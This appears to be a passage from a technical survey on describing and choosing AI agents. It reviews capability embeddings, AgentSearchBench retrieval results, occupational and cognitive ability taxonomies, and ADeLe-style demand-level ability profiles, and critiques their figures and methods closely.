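Some facts about an agent are a poor fit for an embedding. "May draft payments" and "may make payments" are nearly the same text, but the difference matters to an accounts department. Giusti, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Federation of Agents*, a system from the physics laboratory CERN, therefore embed only part of the profile. Each agent publishes a Versioned Capability Vector with six parts:

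| Part | What it records | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Capability embedding | What the agent can do | 768 numbers, optionally reduced to 256 |
| Specification embedding | The agent's goals, rules and prohibitions | Vector |
| Skills | A list of separate skills | Bloom filter: a compact string of bits that shows whether a skill is on the list, with occasional false positives |
| Resources | Needs and guarantees, such as response time and energy use | Numbers |
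| Policies | Regulatory and security labels | Yes-or-no flags |
| Version | How often the agent has updated its entry | Whole number |

A coordinating agent splits a task into subtasks and scores every agent for each one:

score = capability similarity × policy check × resource fit × specification similarity

The policy check is 1 if the agent has all the required labels and 0 otherwise. If the office agent passes the check and has a capability similarity of 0.96, a resource fit of 0.9 and a specification similarity of 0.8, it scores 0.96 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.69. If the subtask requires permission to pay and the agent lacks it, the score is 0, however well the descriptions match.

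The formula oddly leaves out the list of skills. It also multiplies two cosines that can both be negative. Two similarities of −0.5 give +0.25, so an agent that fits the subtask in neither respect can receive a positive score. Treating negative values as zero would solve this.

When the coordinator assigns subtasks, it also multiplies each score by the agent's performance. Performance could be based on test results, but Giusti and colleagues don't specify how to measure it.

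The system scored 0.13 out of 1 on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 conversations about health that a model grades against criteria written by doctors. The paper reports this as 13 times the score of the best single agent in one place and 10 times in another. These ratios are large mainly because the single agent scored close to zero, and the absolute gain is about 0.12.

It is also hard to tell from this result how much the vectors helped, because the full system splits up tasks and lets agents criticise each other's drafts for up to three rounds, and either could account for the gain. The best evidence that the vectors helped is that assigning subtasks at random did much worse. But there were only four agents, all with specifications for general medicine, so the experiment did not test whether the vectors can find the right agent among thousands. Giusti and colleagues acknowledge that agents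 with new kinds of capability may go unused at first, and that they have not solved the problem of providers misrepresenting their agents.

### Vectors from different encoders

Cosine similarity is meaningful only if both vectors come from the same encoder. Each encoder develops its own coordinates in training, so the fifth number from one has no relation to the fifth number from another. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tested this by giving the same texts to pairs of encoders. When the encoders had different underlying language models, their vectors for the same text had an average cosine of about 0, and searching 8,192 texts for the nearest vector from the other encoder almost never found the same text. Encoders with the same underlying model were partly compatible. Their average cosines were 0.38 to 0.68, and the nearest vector belonged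 to the right text at least 99% of the time.

A registry in which each provider picks its own encoder would therefore return meaningless results. *Mod-X* (Ioannides, Constantinou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a translation layer, based on Jha and colleagues' vec2vec method, that maps all vectors into one shared space. Vec2vec trains a network on vectors from two encoders without information about which vectors belong to the same text. Training aims to make translated vectors indistinguishable from real ones in the target space, to return a vector translated there and back to where it started, and to keep vectors that were close together close after translation.

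Jha and colleagues trained the translators on Wikipedia passages and questions. The translators also did well on tweets, but did much worse on medical records or when trained on few vectors. The figures below are for encoders with different underlying models.

| Test of vec2vec | Translations whose nearest vector belonged to the right text |
|---|---|
| Text like the training data (questions and Wikipedia passages) | 82–100% |
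| Tweets | 53–100% (at least 80% for all but one pair) |
| Medical records | 1–60% |
| Translation into CLIP, an encoder for text and images | 0–35% |
| One pair of encoders, 50,000 training vectors from the source encoder | 81% |
| The same pair, 10,000 training vectors | 1% |

Agent descriptions are specialised texts, so the medical records may be a better guide than the Wikipedia passages or the tweets. Ioannides and colleagues have no figures of their own, because they have not built the complete system.

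When descriptions are public, as they are on agent cards, it is simpler for the search service to encode them all with one encoder of its own. Translating vectors is useful only if a provider publishes a vector but withholds the text.

Another option is to require everyone to use the same encoder. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SEMDHT*, do this for a network without a central directory, and also fix the rules for rounding numbers so that all participants compute identical results. Like Giusti and colleagues, they keep strict requirements out of the embedding. For example, an eye clinic and a dental clinic with the same booking interface share an exact label, and the embedding distinguishes their specialities.

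Wang and colleagues' index found 95.5% of the ten nearest descriptions that an exhaustive comparison would have found. This figure measures agreement with the encoder, and they state that their system does not check whether the descriptions are true.

An example from Ioannides and colleagues shows the risk of relying on embeddings to check strict requirements. A client wants direct flights, but the booking agent's interface has no field for them. The researchers assume that the agent's embedding captures "route directness" and treat the requirement as satisfied. But a high similarity to "find and book flights" is no evidence that the agent can exclude connecting flights.

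### AgentSearchBench

Only running the agents can show whether similar descriptions lead to suitable agents. *AgentHub* (2025) proposes an agent registry and includes a small comparison of word-based, embedding and combined search over agent cards. It notes that when agents' claims overlap, their behaviour needs to be checked. Wu, Mammadli and colleagues (2026) ran such checks on a large scale in *AgentSearchBench*. They collected 9,759 agents from the GPT Store, Google Cloud Marketplace and the AgentAI platform, of which 7,867 had interfaces through which a program could run them.

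The benchmark contains 2,952 task queries, which an agent can carry out as they stand, such as turning a particular *Nature* article into a mind map. Of these, 500 combine several subtasks that may need different agents. The benchmark also includes 259 high-level descriptions, such as "Monitor, summarize, and compare news and web sources". Wu and colleagues linked each description to about ten queries and judged agents by their results on those queries.

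A language model wrote the queries from the agents' documentation. For each query, a combination of three search methods selected 20 agents, which then attempted it, giving 66,740 runs in total. A language model graded every answer from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or 5 counted as success. On 500 runs, its verdicts agreed with human judgements 96.67% of the time, so grading errors are unlikely to explain the main results.

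The main score is NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which is higher when a search places suitable agents nearer the top. An agent in position i adds its relevance divided by log₂(i + 1) to the total, so a fully suitable agent adds 1 in first place, 0.63 in second, 0.5 in third and 0.43 in fourth. If there are two fully suitable agents and a search puts them second and fourth, the total is 0.63 + 0.43 = 1.06, while a perfect order would give 1 + 0.63 = 1.63. The NDCG is then 1.06/1.63, or 65 on a scale from 0 to 100. NDCG@5 counts only the first five places.

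In the first test, each method searched the whole collection. ToolRet, an encoder trained to find software tools, had the best published NDCG@5 on queries, at 37.5. The general-purpose encoder BGE had the best published score on high-level descriptions, at 23.1.

These two figures seem to be NDCG@1 scores, although the column heading says NDCG@5. In every row, the NDCG equals the precision, the share of returned agents that are suitable. The two are always equal when only the top result counts, but would be very unlikely to match in every row when five results count. The recall figures also fit cutoffs of 1, 5 and 20 better than the stated 5, 10 and 20. If so, the top-ranked agent was suitable for 37.5% of queries and 23.1% of descriptions, and the best true NDCG@5 scores are 31.7 and 20.1.

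Finding agents for a whole high-level description was harder still. Even the first 20 results from the best methods covered every part of the task for only 3.4% of descriptions.

In the second test, called reranking, each method ranked the 20 agents with the best results on a task.

| NDCG@5 in reranking | Task queries | High-level descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 51.0 | 48.3 |
| Best method (GPT-5.2 as ranker) | 64.6 | 64.7 |
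| Perfect order | 100 | 100 |

Random order scores about 50 because all the candidates are fairly good, so a score of 65 is less impressive than it looks. On queries, the best method covered about 28% of the distance from random to perfect order, and one small model did worse than chance. Wu and colleagues conclude that there is a persistent gap between agents' descriptions and their performance.

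### Does the design support that conclusion?

Several choices in the benchmark affect the size of this gap, and they don't all push in the same direction.

The retrieval scores are hard to interpret because only 20 agents were tested on each query. Untested agents have no recorded successes, so a method gets no credit for finding a good one. The two leading methods, BGE and ToolRet, also have an advantage because they were two of the three methods used to select the agents for testing. And because the selection relied on text, most agents that would succeed despite an unpromising description were never tested, so the benchmark can't show how common they are.

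Writing the queries from agents' documentation probably makes text search look better than it is, because each query's wording comes partly from the description of an agent that should suit the task. On queries from two existing benchmarks, the best NDCG@5 was only 19.4 for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and 16.6 for a set of financial research tasks. Wu and colleagues point out that the collection may contain no suitable agent for some of these queries, which would also lower the scores.

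The benchmark also gives less credit, for example half, to an agent that succeeds at something its documentation doesn't mention, because Wu and colleagues consider such successes less reliable. That may be sensible for a buyer, but it means the study tests the descriptions against a standard that partly depends on them. A ranker that reads only documentation will agree with this standard more often than it would with the plain results.

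The reranking result is therefore the stronger evidence. The best ranker recovered less than a third of the possible improvement over chance, even though the queries and the discount both favour descriptions. But this result applies only to choosing among good candidates. Descriptions may do much better at separating an agent that can file expenses from one that can't.

### Trial runs as a ranking signal

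If descriptions are weak evidence, a search service could test the candidate agents before ranking them. Wu and colleagues had a language model write trial queries for 100 of the high-level descriptions. They then ran the candidate agents on these queries and gave the responses to four rankers as additional evidence.

| Ranker | NDCG@5 without trial runs | With trial runs | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
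| BGE Reranker v2 | 57.93 | 58.16 | +0.40% |
| Tool-Rank 8B | 60.82 | 61.71 | +1.46% |
| Qwen Reranker 4B | 60.96 | 61.91 | +1.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.25 | 59.60 | −2.69% |

The largest gain was less than one point, and the strongest ranker got worse. Over the first ten places, all four rankers improved, but by at most 0.66%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the abstract's statement that such signals can "substantially" improve rankings.

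The abstract's claim also covers a signal that is easier to obtain, the usage examples in an agent's full documentation. Wu and colleagues report that most search methods improved when the index included these examples. But their figures for high-level descriptions are mixed. Scored on the top 20 results, five of twelve methods did better with the full documents and seven did worse, including ToolRet, which fell from 17.2 to 13.4.

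Test results can still be useful for ranking. The benchmark bases its correct ranking mainly on how agents perform on about ten queries per description, so enough runs on similar queries should come close to reproducing it. A trial can't separate candidates that all answer it equally well, and Wu and colleagues found that trials helped most when response quality varied. For the office agent, a receipt in two currencies might be a better trial than a simple train ticket, which almost any expense agent could handle.

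## Task lists and ability levels used as categories

A trial run shows how an agent did on one task. To say anything more general, a tester has to sort tasks into categories and report a result for each. The categories can come from the work people do, from human abilities or from the functions of an agent. Filing an expense claim, for example, counts as clerical work in the first system, language and memory in the second, and tool use and document handling in the third. The choice of system affects which agents look alike, and the weight given to each category can decide which agent ranks first.

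### Categories taken from work

O*NET is the main US database of occupations. Release 30.2 contains 18,796 task statements for 923 occupations, along with workers' ratings of how important each task is and how often they do it. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) uses this list to estimate how much work people could hand over to AI agents. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, assigned every task to one of four levels. The examples below are invented.

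| Level | What an agent can do | Example from an accounts department |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no meaningful role | Nothing substantial | Counting the petty cash |
| 1: augmentation | Assist a person at each step | Suggesting wording for a reply about a disputed claim |
| 2: partial delegation | Complete substantial steps alone, while a person does or corrects the rest | Filling in a claim that a clerk then corrects |
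| 3: full delegation | Complete the whole task to a competent worker's standard | Filing a claim that the clerk only has to accept |

The models also recorded four barriers to delegation. A task has a physical barrier if someone must be present or handle objects, and an accountability barrier if a law, licence or liability requires a person to do it or sign for it. It has a trust barrier if it depends on care or persuasion in person, and an access barrier if it needs systems, data or places an agent would not normally reach. One task can have several barriers. Accountability barriers affect 45% of professionals' work but only 11% of clerical work, which helps explain why clerks have the largest share of fully delegable tasks.

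The two models disagreed on about a third of the tasks, and in those cases the lower level counted. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks at level 2 or 3, with each task weighted by importance and frequency. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño then weight by employment in 146 countries and estimate that agents could take over at least part of 35.2% of the world's work, and all of 2.5%. They call these shares of "task time", but importance multiplied by frequency doesn't measure hours.

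The totals depend heavily on the rater. Sonnet's ratings alone give 35.3% and Haiku's give 51.4%. When a system prompt described Sonnet as a coding agent with tools, the share of 1,500 sampled tasks it placed at level 2 or above rose from 38% to 57%. People who rated 300 tasks without seeing the models' answers chose the same level as the models 71% of the time. But of the 50 tasks these people considered fully delegable, the models put 42 at level 2. The 2.5% figure is therefore much less certain than the general finding that office work is easier to delegate than manual work.

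A more basic limitation for comparing agents is that the index's ratings are models' judgments of what publicly available software agents could do in October 2026, and nobody ran an agent on the tasks. The coding agent and the office agent would get the same ratings, and the warehouse robot can't be rated because the rubric assumes an agent without a body. A tester could still use the O*NET list as a set of categories by running each agent on a sample of tasks from each occupation.

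### Categories taken from human abilities

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has nine AI Capability Indicators, which cover abilities such as language, social interaction, creativity and physical skills. *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes each indicator as a five-level scale. Level 1 contains solved problems, such as retrieving information with Google Search, and at level 5 AI reproduces every aspect of the human ability. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped build the scales. AI's rating on each scale is the highest level at which it performs reliably, based on benchmarks, competitions and studies of individual systems, with expert judgement where tests are lacking.

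In November 2024, the OECD rated AI systems between levels 2 and 3, so its ratings are a poor guide to what AI can do now. It planned a first update for early 2026. The ratings describe the state of the art across all systems rather than any single system, so a language model may set the level for language and a robot the level for physical skills. The OECD doesn't add up the nine levels, but it suggests that level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

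*The OECD AI exposure measure*, published in May 2026, compares the indicators with what occupations require. A smaller gap means that AI is closer to the job's ability profile. Office and administrative support has the smallest total gap (Digital Watch, *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*). Production occupations come next, with a gap of 2.0, and community and social service has the largest, at 6.4 (Wealth Professional, *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?*).

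The OECD ranks production work among the work most exposed to AI, but Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño place it among the least exposed, considering only 18% of the work of plant and machine operators delegable. The most likely reason for the difference is that the OECD counts robots and machine vision as AI, whereas the delegation index leaves them out.

Another set of categories comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from correlations between people's scores on different mental tests. It arranges abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory to define AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests a system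 in ten areas, each worth 10% of the total score. Unlike the OECD's levels, this score describes one particular system. But because the areas count equally, a system with no long-term memory can score 90%, even if the lack of memory makes it useless for a job that lasts weeks.

Google DeepMind's cognitive framework also has ten abilities, including perception, memory and social cognition. It proposes giving AI systems and a representative sample of adults the same tasks, and placing each system within the range of human results for each ability.

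### Categories taken from what agents do

*AgentOmnia* (2026), by a team at Huawei Cloud, starts from the functions of an agent. The team wrote its list of ten capabilities by hand, drawing on existing benchmarks:

- task understanding
- information gathering
- planning and decision making
- state management (keeping track of progress and of changes in the environment)
- tool use
- code and programmatic operations
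- data analysis
- office and document handling
- interactive collaboration
- reliability and safety

*OmniaBench* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) labels each task with all the capabilities it requires, without dividing those capabilities into levels. An agent's score for a capability comes from its results on the tasks with that label. The harder version has 644 tasks. A language model checks most runs against a list of requirements, and the agent passes only if it meets every one. Code checks the remaining 30 tasks. The overall score is the share of tasks passed, so every task counts equally.

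Because tasks have several labels, the capability scores are hard to interpret. Suppose an expense claim task is labelled with planning, tool use and document handling. If the office agent operates the accounts program perfectly but plans the steps in the wrong order, it fails the task, and all three scores fall. Such failures are probably common. When Shen and colleagues classified the errors of Claude Opus 4.7, 37% concerned planning and a much smaller share concerned tool use. A low tool-use score may therefore reflect an agent's planning more than its use of tools.

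### When weights change the ranking

A total score multiplies the result in each category by a weight and adds up the products. Agent A ranks above agent B if

w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … > 0

where a and b are the agents' scores and w is the weight of each category. If A is ahead in every category, no choice of positive weights can put B first. If each agent leads somewhere, the weights decide.

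OmniaBench provides a real example. It also sorts its tasks by setting: the operations of particular industries, services for consumers, and general employee tasks such as email and reimbursement. Two models, both running with the same tools and limits, had these pass rates in mid-2026:

| Pass rate (%) | Industry operations | Consumer services | Employee tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.68 | 60.47 | 48.11 |
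| GLM-5.2 | 57.28 | 55.81 | 57.55 |
| Difference | +3.40 | +4.66 | −9.44 |

Now suppose a travel company wants an agent for a job that consists of 60% industry operations, 30% consumer services and 10% employee tasks.

| Weights | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (one third each) | 56.4 | **56.9** |
| Travel company's job (60%, 30%, 10%) | **59.4** | 56.9 |
| Every task counts equally, as in the published ranking | **58.5** | 56.8 |

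GLM-5.2 leads when the categories are weighted equally, but Claude Sonnet 5 leads with the weights from the job. If the first two categories have equal weights, the lead changes when employee tasks make up about 30% of the total weight. The published ranking also reflects a particular mix of work, since only about a sixth of the benchmark's tasks are employee tasks.

The example shows how the arithmetic works, but it is weak evidence about these two models. The percentages imply that Claude Sonnet 5 passed 51 of 106 employee tasks and GLM-5.2 passed 61. The reversal depends entirely on this ten-task difference, which could easily be partly due to chance.

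Rankings can be much more stable when the weights come from real workers. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 410 employees in six fields, from warehousing to client care. The employees chose the five most important activities in their work. For each activity, they picked five of 18 cognitive capabilities and divided 100 points among them. The researchers used these points as weights to combine the estimated abilities of each of six language models.

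Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, and the order of the others changed little. The main exceptions were social activities such as building rapport, where GPT-4o mini rose to the top of the middle group. Rankings were stable because employees gave planning, memory and language a lot of weight in nearly every activity, so the activities differed less than their titles suggest. A buyer choosing between two agents with similar strengths may not need to worry much about the weights. The weights matter more when one agent is better at documents and the other at conversation.

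### The case for and against human categories

The strongest practical argument for human categories is that people understand them. The OECD points out that benchmark results mean little to non-experts, and that even AI researchers are unsure how these results relate to real work. A short list of abilities is also easier to grasp than thousands of work tasks. Because human abilities change slowly, the categories can stay the same while AI improves.

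Human categories also connect agents to jobs. Workers are well placed to say what their own work requires, as Prunty and colleagues argue, though they may be bad at predicting what an AI system can do. Their answers about job requirements remain useful when a new model comes out, whereas a judgement such as "agents can do this task" has to be made again.

The first objection to using these lists for AI systems is that they leave out abilities all adults share. Employers don't ask whether an applicant for a warehouse job knows that a box still exists when it is behind another box. O*NET's skills therefore concentrate on what distinguishes one worker from another. An AI system may have expert knowledge and still lack an ability that every adult has, so a list made for hiring people can miss the reason the system fails.

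Asking workers doesn't fully solve this problem. The employees in the survey rarely chose spatial reasoning or object permanence (knowing that hidden objects still exist). Prunty and colleagues suggest that people may overlook abilities they use automatically. These omissions could also make the jobs look more alike than they are, because each employee could name only five capabilities per activity.

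Human lists also include abilities that mean little for some machines. Edwin Fleishman's taxonomy, which describes jobs by the abilities they demand, emphasizes strength and physical coordination. Prunty and colleagues object that these don't apply to AI. They don't apply to the coding agent, but they do apply to the warehouse robot, so a common scale should mark such abilities "not applicable" for some agents instead of deleting them.

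A machine may also do the same job in a different way. Human programmers rely on planning and practised skills, but Prunty and colleagues suggest that AI systems often succeed by matching statistical patterns. If so, a list of the abilities people need for programming may not describe what a coding agent needs. Similarly, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory groups abilities together because people who are good at one tend to be good at the others, which need not be true of machines.

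These objections matter more for predicting an agent's failures than for describing a job. The travel company can sensibly state its needs in human categories. A developer trying to find out why an agent keeps failing will learn more from categories such as state management, provided that the tests can separate them.

### Differences in difficulty within a category

A category label doesn't show how hard the tasks are. Suppose two office agents are tested on the same 100 claims, of which 80 are simple and 20 involve two currencies, and each agent files 60 correctly.

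| | Simple claims | Claims in two currencies | Test total | Expected total if half the claims are in two currencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60 of 80 (75%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 60% | 37.5% |
| Agent B | 52 of 80 (65%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 60% | 52.5% |

Both agents score 60% for "expense claims", but a firm whose staff often travel abroad should choose agent B. Weighting the category more heavily wouldn't help, because the agents differ within it. The points from the employee survey have the same limitation, because they show how important an ability is for an activity but not how much of it the activity requires. Language skill may be equally important for answering routine emails and drafting contracts, although drafting contracts requires far more of it.

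Levels recover some of this information, but each level is a category too. In the delegation index, proofreading clerks and client information workers both score 100% because all their tasks reach at least level 2. Yet level 3 accounts for 68% of the proofreading clerks' work and only 5% of the client information workers' work.

*AgentOmnia* records difficulty separately from capability. It marks each task for eight sources of difficulty, such as an ambiguous goal, conflicting information or evidence spread over many documents. Two document tasks can then have the same capability label but different difficulty marks, which helps a developer see whether an agent struggles with documents in general or only with long ones. Each mark is only a yes or a no, so the mark for conflicting information would not show whether a claim with three conflicting receipts is harder than an audit with three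 hundred.

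## Ability profiles built from the rated demands of tasks

A demand level rates how much of one ability a task requires, so a claim with three conflicting receipts can be rated lower than an audit with three hundred. A tester who rates enough tasks and runs an agent on them can use its successes and failures to find the level at which it starts to fail for each ability. Those levels form the agent's ability profile. A buyer can then rate a new task on the same scales and estimate, before running the agent, whether it will succeed.

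The best-known method of this kind is ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". Zhou and colleagues described it in a preprint in March 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026. The figures below come from the preprint unless the text mentions the *Nature* supplement.

### The 18 rubrics

ADeLe rates every test item on 18 scales:

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities (11) | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
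| Knowledge (5) | Applied, formal, natural and social sciences; everyday knowledge |
| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality; volume |

Each scale has a rubric that describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high), with three example tasks per level. In a classic psychological test, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test taker has to say where Sally will look for it. This task may be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. To make levels comparable across scales, Zhou and colleagues spaced them using the rule of thumb that about a tenth as many people can do a task at each level as at the level below.

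The last two scales measure difficulty that has little to do with ability. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need. Ten simple additions, marked correct only if all ten are right, are harder than one but require the same quantitative reasoning. Atypicality reflects how unlikely the item is to have appeared in textbooks or on the internet. This matters because a model may have memorised a common item. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

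### From ratings to an ability

The method has five steps:

1. The language model GPT-4o reads one rubric and one item, reasons step by step and gives a whole number from 0 to 5. It repeats this for all 18 rubrics.
2. The model under test attempts every item, and two language models grade its answers.
3. For each level of a scale, the tester keeps only the items on which no other demand is higher than that level.
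4. The tester calculates the success rate at each level and fits a falling logistic curve through the points.
5. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

The third step keeps other demands from dominating. Zhou and colleagues give two items that both demand level 2 of identifying relevant information. One, about a population figure, has no demand above 2, so it counts towards the curve. The other, a medical calculation for a 58-year-old man, doesn't count because it also demands level 5 knowledge of applied sciences, and a model that failed it might lack only the medical knowledge. Keeping only items with a single demand would be cleaner, but such items are too rare.

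A 50% success rate is too low for most buyers, so they need to give the model less demanding tasks. The steeper the curve, the less the demand has to drop. If the curve has a steepness of 2, a model with an ability of 4 reaches 95% success about 1.5 levels (ln 19 / 2) below its ability, at a demand level of about 2.5.

In practice, Zhou and colleagues calculate ability as the area under the curve. For a logistic curve that crosses 50% at level b with steepness k, this area is

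ln(1 + exp(kb)) / k

With b = 4 and k = 2, the area is 4.00, so the two definitions agree. With b = 1 and k = 1, it is 1.31, so the definitions differ for weak models, whose curves start well below 100%. The area has the advantage that it can't be negative.

The estimates are also less certain at the top of the scale. To make every curve fall, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point with no successes at level 20 and give it half the weight. Some models' estimated abilities exceed 5, the highest level raters could assign, so these estimates depend heavily on the artificial point. The strongest model tested, OpenAI's o1, answered 84% of the items correctly, and current models would probably exceed the scale by more. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that would divide the items at 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+.

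### The items, the models and the raters

The battery contains 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues started with 21,996 items and removed those with doubtful answers, subjective or ambiguous wording, missing ratings or answers that the two grading models judged differently. They tested 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The weakest, Babbage-002, answered 10% of the items correctly.

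To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people rated 50 items per scale, with three people per item. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. It was lowest, at 0.70, for knowledge of social sciences. The raters then discussed items on which they differed by two levels or more and settled the rest by majority vote. This consensus correlated with GPT-4o's ratings at 0.86 on average, ranging from 0.75 to 0.94 across the scales.

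The figure of 0.86 may not be a correlation, because a table in the methods gives the same average as a value of the agreement index. Unlike a correlation, the index would reveal a rater who always chose one level too high. The five raters were also authors of the paper, and people outside the project might agree less.

### What the ratings show about benchmarks and models

The ratings show which abilities a benchmark demands. Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks lack specificity, meaning that they also demand abilities they were not supposed to test. The Civil Service Examination, for example, is meant to measure logical reasoning, but it also demands a good deal of most other abilities, so a model could fail it without being bad at logic.

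Other benchmarks lack sensitivity because their items cover only a narrow range of levels. TimeQA and TimeDial test reasoning about time, but their demands vary too little to show much about how a model's performance changes as the problems get harder. Most of the 20 benchmarks hardly test spatial reasoning or modelling other minds.

In the *Nature* supplement, Zhou and colleagues report that atypicality, volume and unguessability alone predict a model's success fairly well. A model's score on these benchmarks therefore depends a good deal on how familiar, long and guessable the questions are.

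The profiles also show differences that an average score would hide. Larger models had more knowledge, while models trained to reason at length did better at logic and mathematics. The reasoning models were also better at identifying relevant information and modelling other minds, although the result for modelling other minds is based on only about 300 items.

### Predicting success on new tasks

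The simplest prediction is that a system will probably fail if a task demands more of any ability than the system has. For their main results, Zhou and colleagues used a more powerful predictor, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They trained it to use an item's 18 demand levels and its unguessability to predict whether a particular model would succeed. They compared it with a random forest that used word embeddings of the question, and with a small Llama model fine-tuned on the question text.

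The table gives two measures, averaged over the 15 models with more weight for the more accurate ones. The first is AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a random success than to a random failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The second, in brackets, is the calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual success rates.

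| Items to predict | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks seen in training | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
| From new tasks | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

On familiar tasks, the predictor trained on demand levels separated successes from failures no better than the fine-tuned Llama did, but its probabilities were more accurate. On new tasks and new benchmarks, it did better on both measures. Once the ratings existed, training it took 4 seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with about 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned Llama.

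The comparison with embeddings is less impressive than it looks because the embeddings came from GloVe, an old method that gives each word a fixed vector, and averaging the vectors discards the order of the words. A modern encoder might do much better. The fine-tuned model is a stronger baseline, and the demand levels beat it by 0.055 on new benchmarks. But the demand levels' AUROC for o1 fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, and it fell by similar amounts for the other reasoning models.

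These results support the ratings more than the ability profiles. The random forest never uses the 18 ability estimates, so it could predict well even if some of them were wrong. It also predicts nearly as well with only six of its 19 inputs, with AUROC falling by 0.01 to 0.03 on average. Good prediction is therefore little evidence that all 18 abilities are distinct, though the other scales may still help to explain a failure.

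### Choosing a small test with Scales++

Running thousands of items on every new model is expensive. Zhou and colleagues found that 6,179 items, chosen to avoid near-duplicates, gave almost the same profiles as the full battery. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) uses demand levels to shrink other benchmarks much further.

One method for predicting a model's full benchmark score from a few items rates each item on 16 of the scales and groups items with similar demands. The model attempts one item from each group, and weighting each result by the size of its group gives a first estimate of the score. Success curves fitted to the same results give a second estimate, and the final score is a weighted average of the two. The method predicted full scores with a mean absolute error of 3.2% using 0.25% of the items in the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six benchmarks, and 2.9%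 using 2% of the items in Humanity's Last Exam.

Earlier methods chose items based on which ones previous models had got right, so somebody first had to run many models on the whole benchmark. Bean and colleagues' method needs only the ratings, so it can be used on a benchmark that nobody has run yet. But it estimates the total score, and that estimate has the same weaknesses as the score.

### The Cambridge workplace pipeline

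In their August 2026 study, Prunty and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Cambridge, adapted ADeLe to choose AI systems for jobs. They used a survey of 410 employees to weight work activities, and wrote rubrics for their own set of 18 capabilities, which cover memory, control of attention and behaviour, understanding of objects and space, and social skills.

Prunty and colleagues had two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rate the demands that 19,535 items from 22 benchmarks place on 18 capabilities. The two models' ratings were almost unrelated for attention and inhibitory control and for prospective memory (remembering to do something later), with rank correlations of 0.09 or less, so the researchers dropped both capabilities. For the other 16, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.81, and the researchers averaged the two models' ratings.

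Many of the 16 demands rose and fell together from item to item, which makes it hard to tell which ability caused a failure. Prunty and colleagues therefore merged them into eight:

- information integration and control
- language
- semantic memory (knowledge of facts)
- episodic memory (memory of events)
- action planning and simulation
- instrumental reasoning
- social cognition
- object permanence

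ADeLe fits a separate curve for each ability. Prunty and colleagues instead estimate all eight abilities together with measurement layouts, a kind of Bayesian item response model. The model calculates a margin, the system's ability minus the demand level, only for the abilities that an item demands. It combines these margins into a single number z, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

The estimation starts from a broad assumption about each ability and finds the combinations of abilities that would make the observed successes and failures likely. This gives a range of plausible values for each ability, which is wide if the items provide little information about it.

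### Compensating and bottleneck abilities

The pooling rule determines whether a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another. Sometimes it can, as when a person recognises a friend by voice because it is too dark to see a face. In other cases the weakest ability limits performance. For example, excellent spatial reasoning won't enable someone to drive if they have never learned to operate a car.

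Prunty and colleagues cover both cases with one formula, called a soft minimum:

z = α − (1/τ) ln[(1/K) Σ exp(−τmₖ)]

Here K is the number of abilities that the item demands, mₖ is the margin on the kth ability and α is an intercept that raises or lowers the chance of success on every item. The temperature τ controls how much the weakest ability matters. The formula approaches a plain average of the margins as τ approaches 0, and the smallest margin as τ grows.

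Suppose a task demands language and planning. A system has a margin of +2 on language and −1 on planning, and the intercept is 0. With a temperature of 2, the two exponentials are exp(−4) = 0.018 and exp(2) = 7.389. Their mean is 3.704, whose logarithm is 1.309, so z = −1.309/2 = −0.65. The same margins give very different predictions under different rules:

| Pooling rule | z | Chance of success |
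|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.50 | 62% |
| Soft minimum, temperature 1 | −0.36 | 41% |
| Soft minimum, temperature 2 | −0.65 | 34% |
| Strict minimum | −1.00 | 27% |

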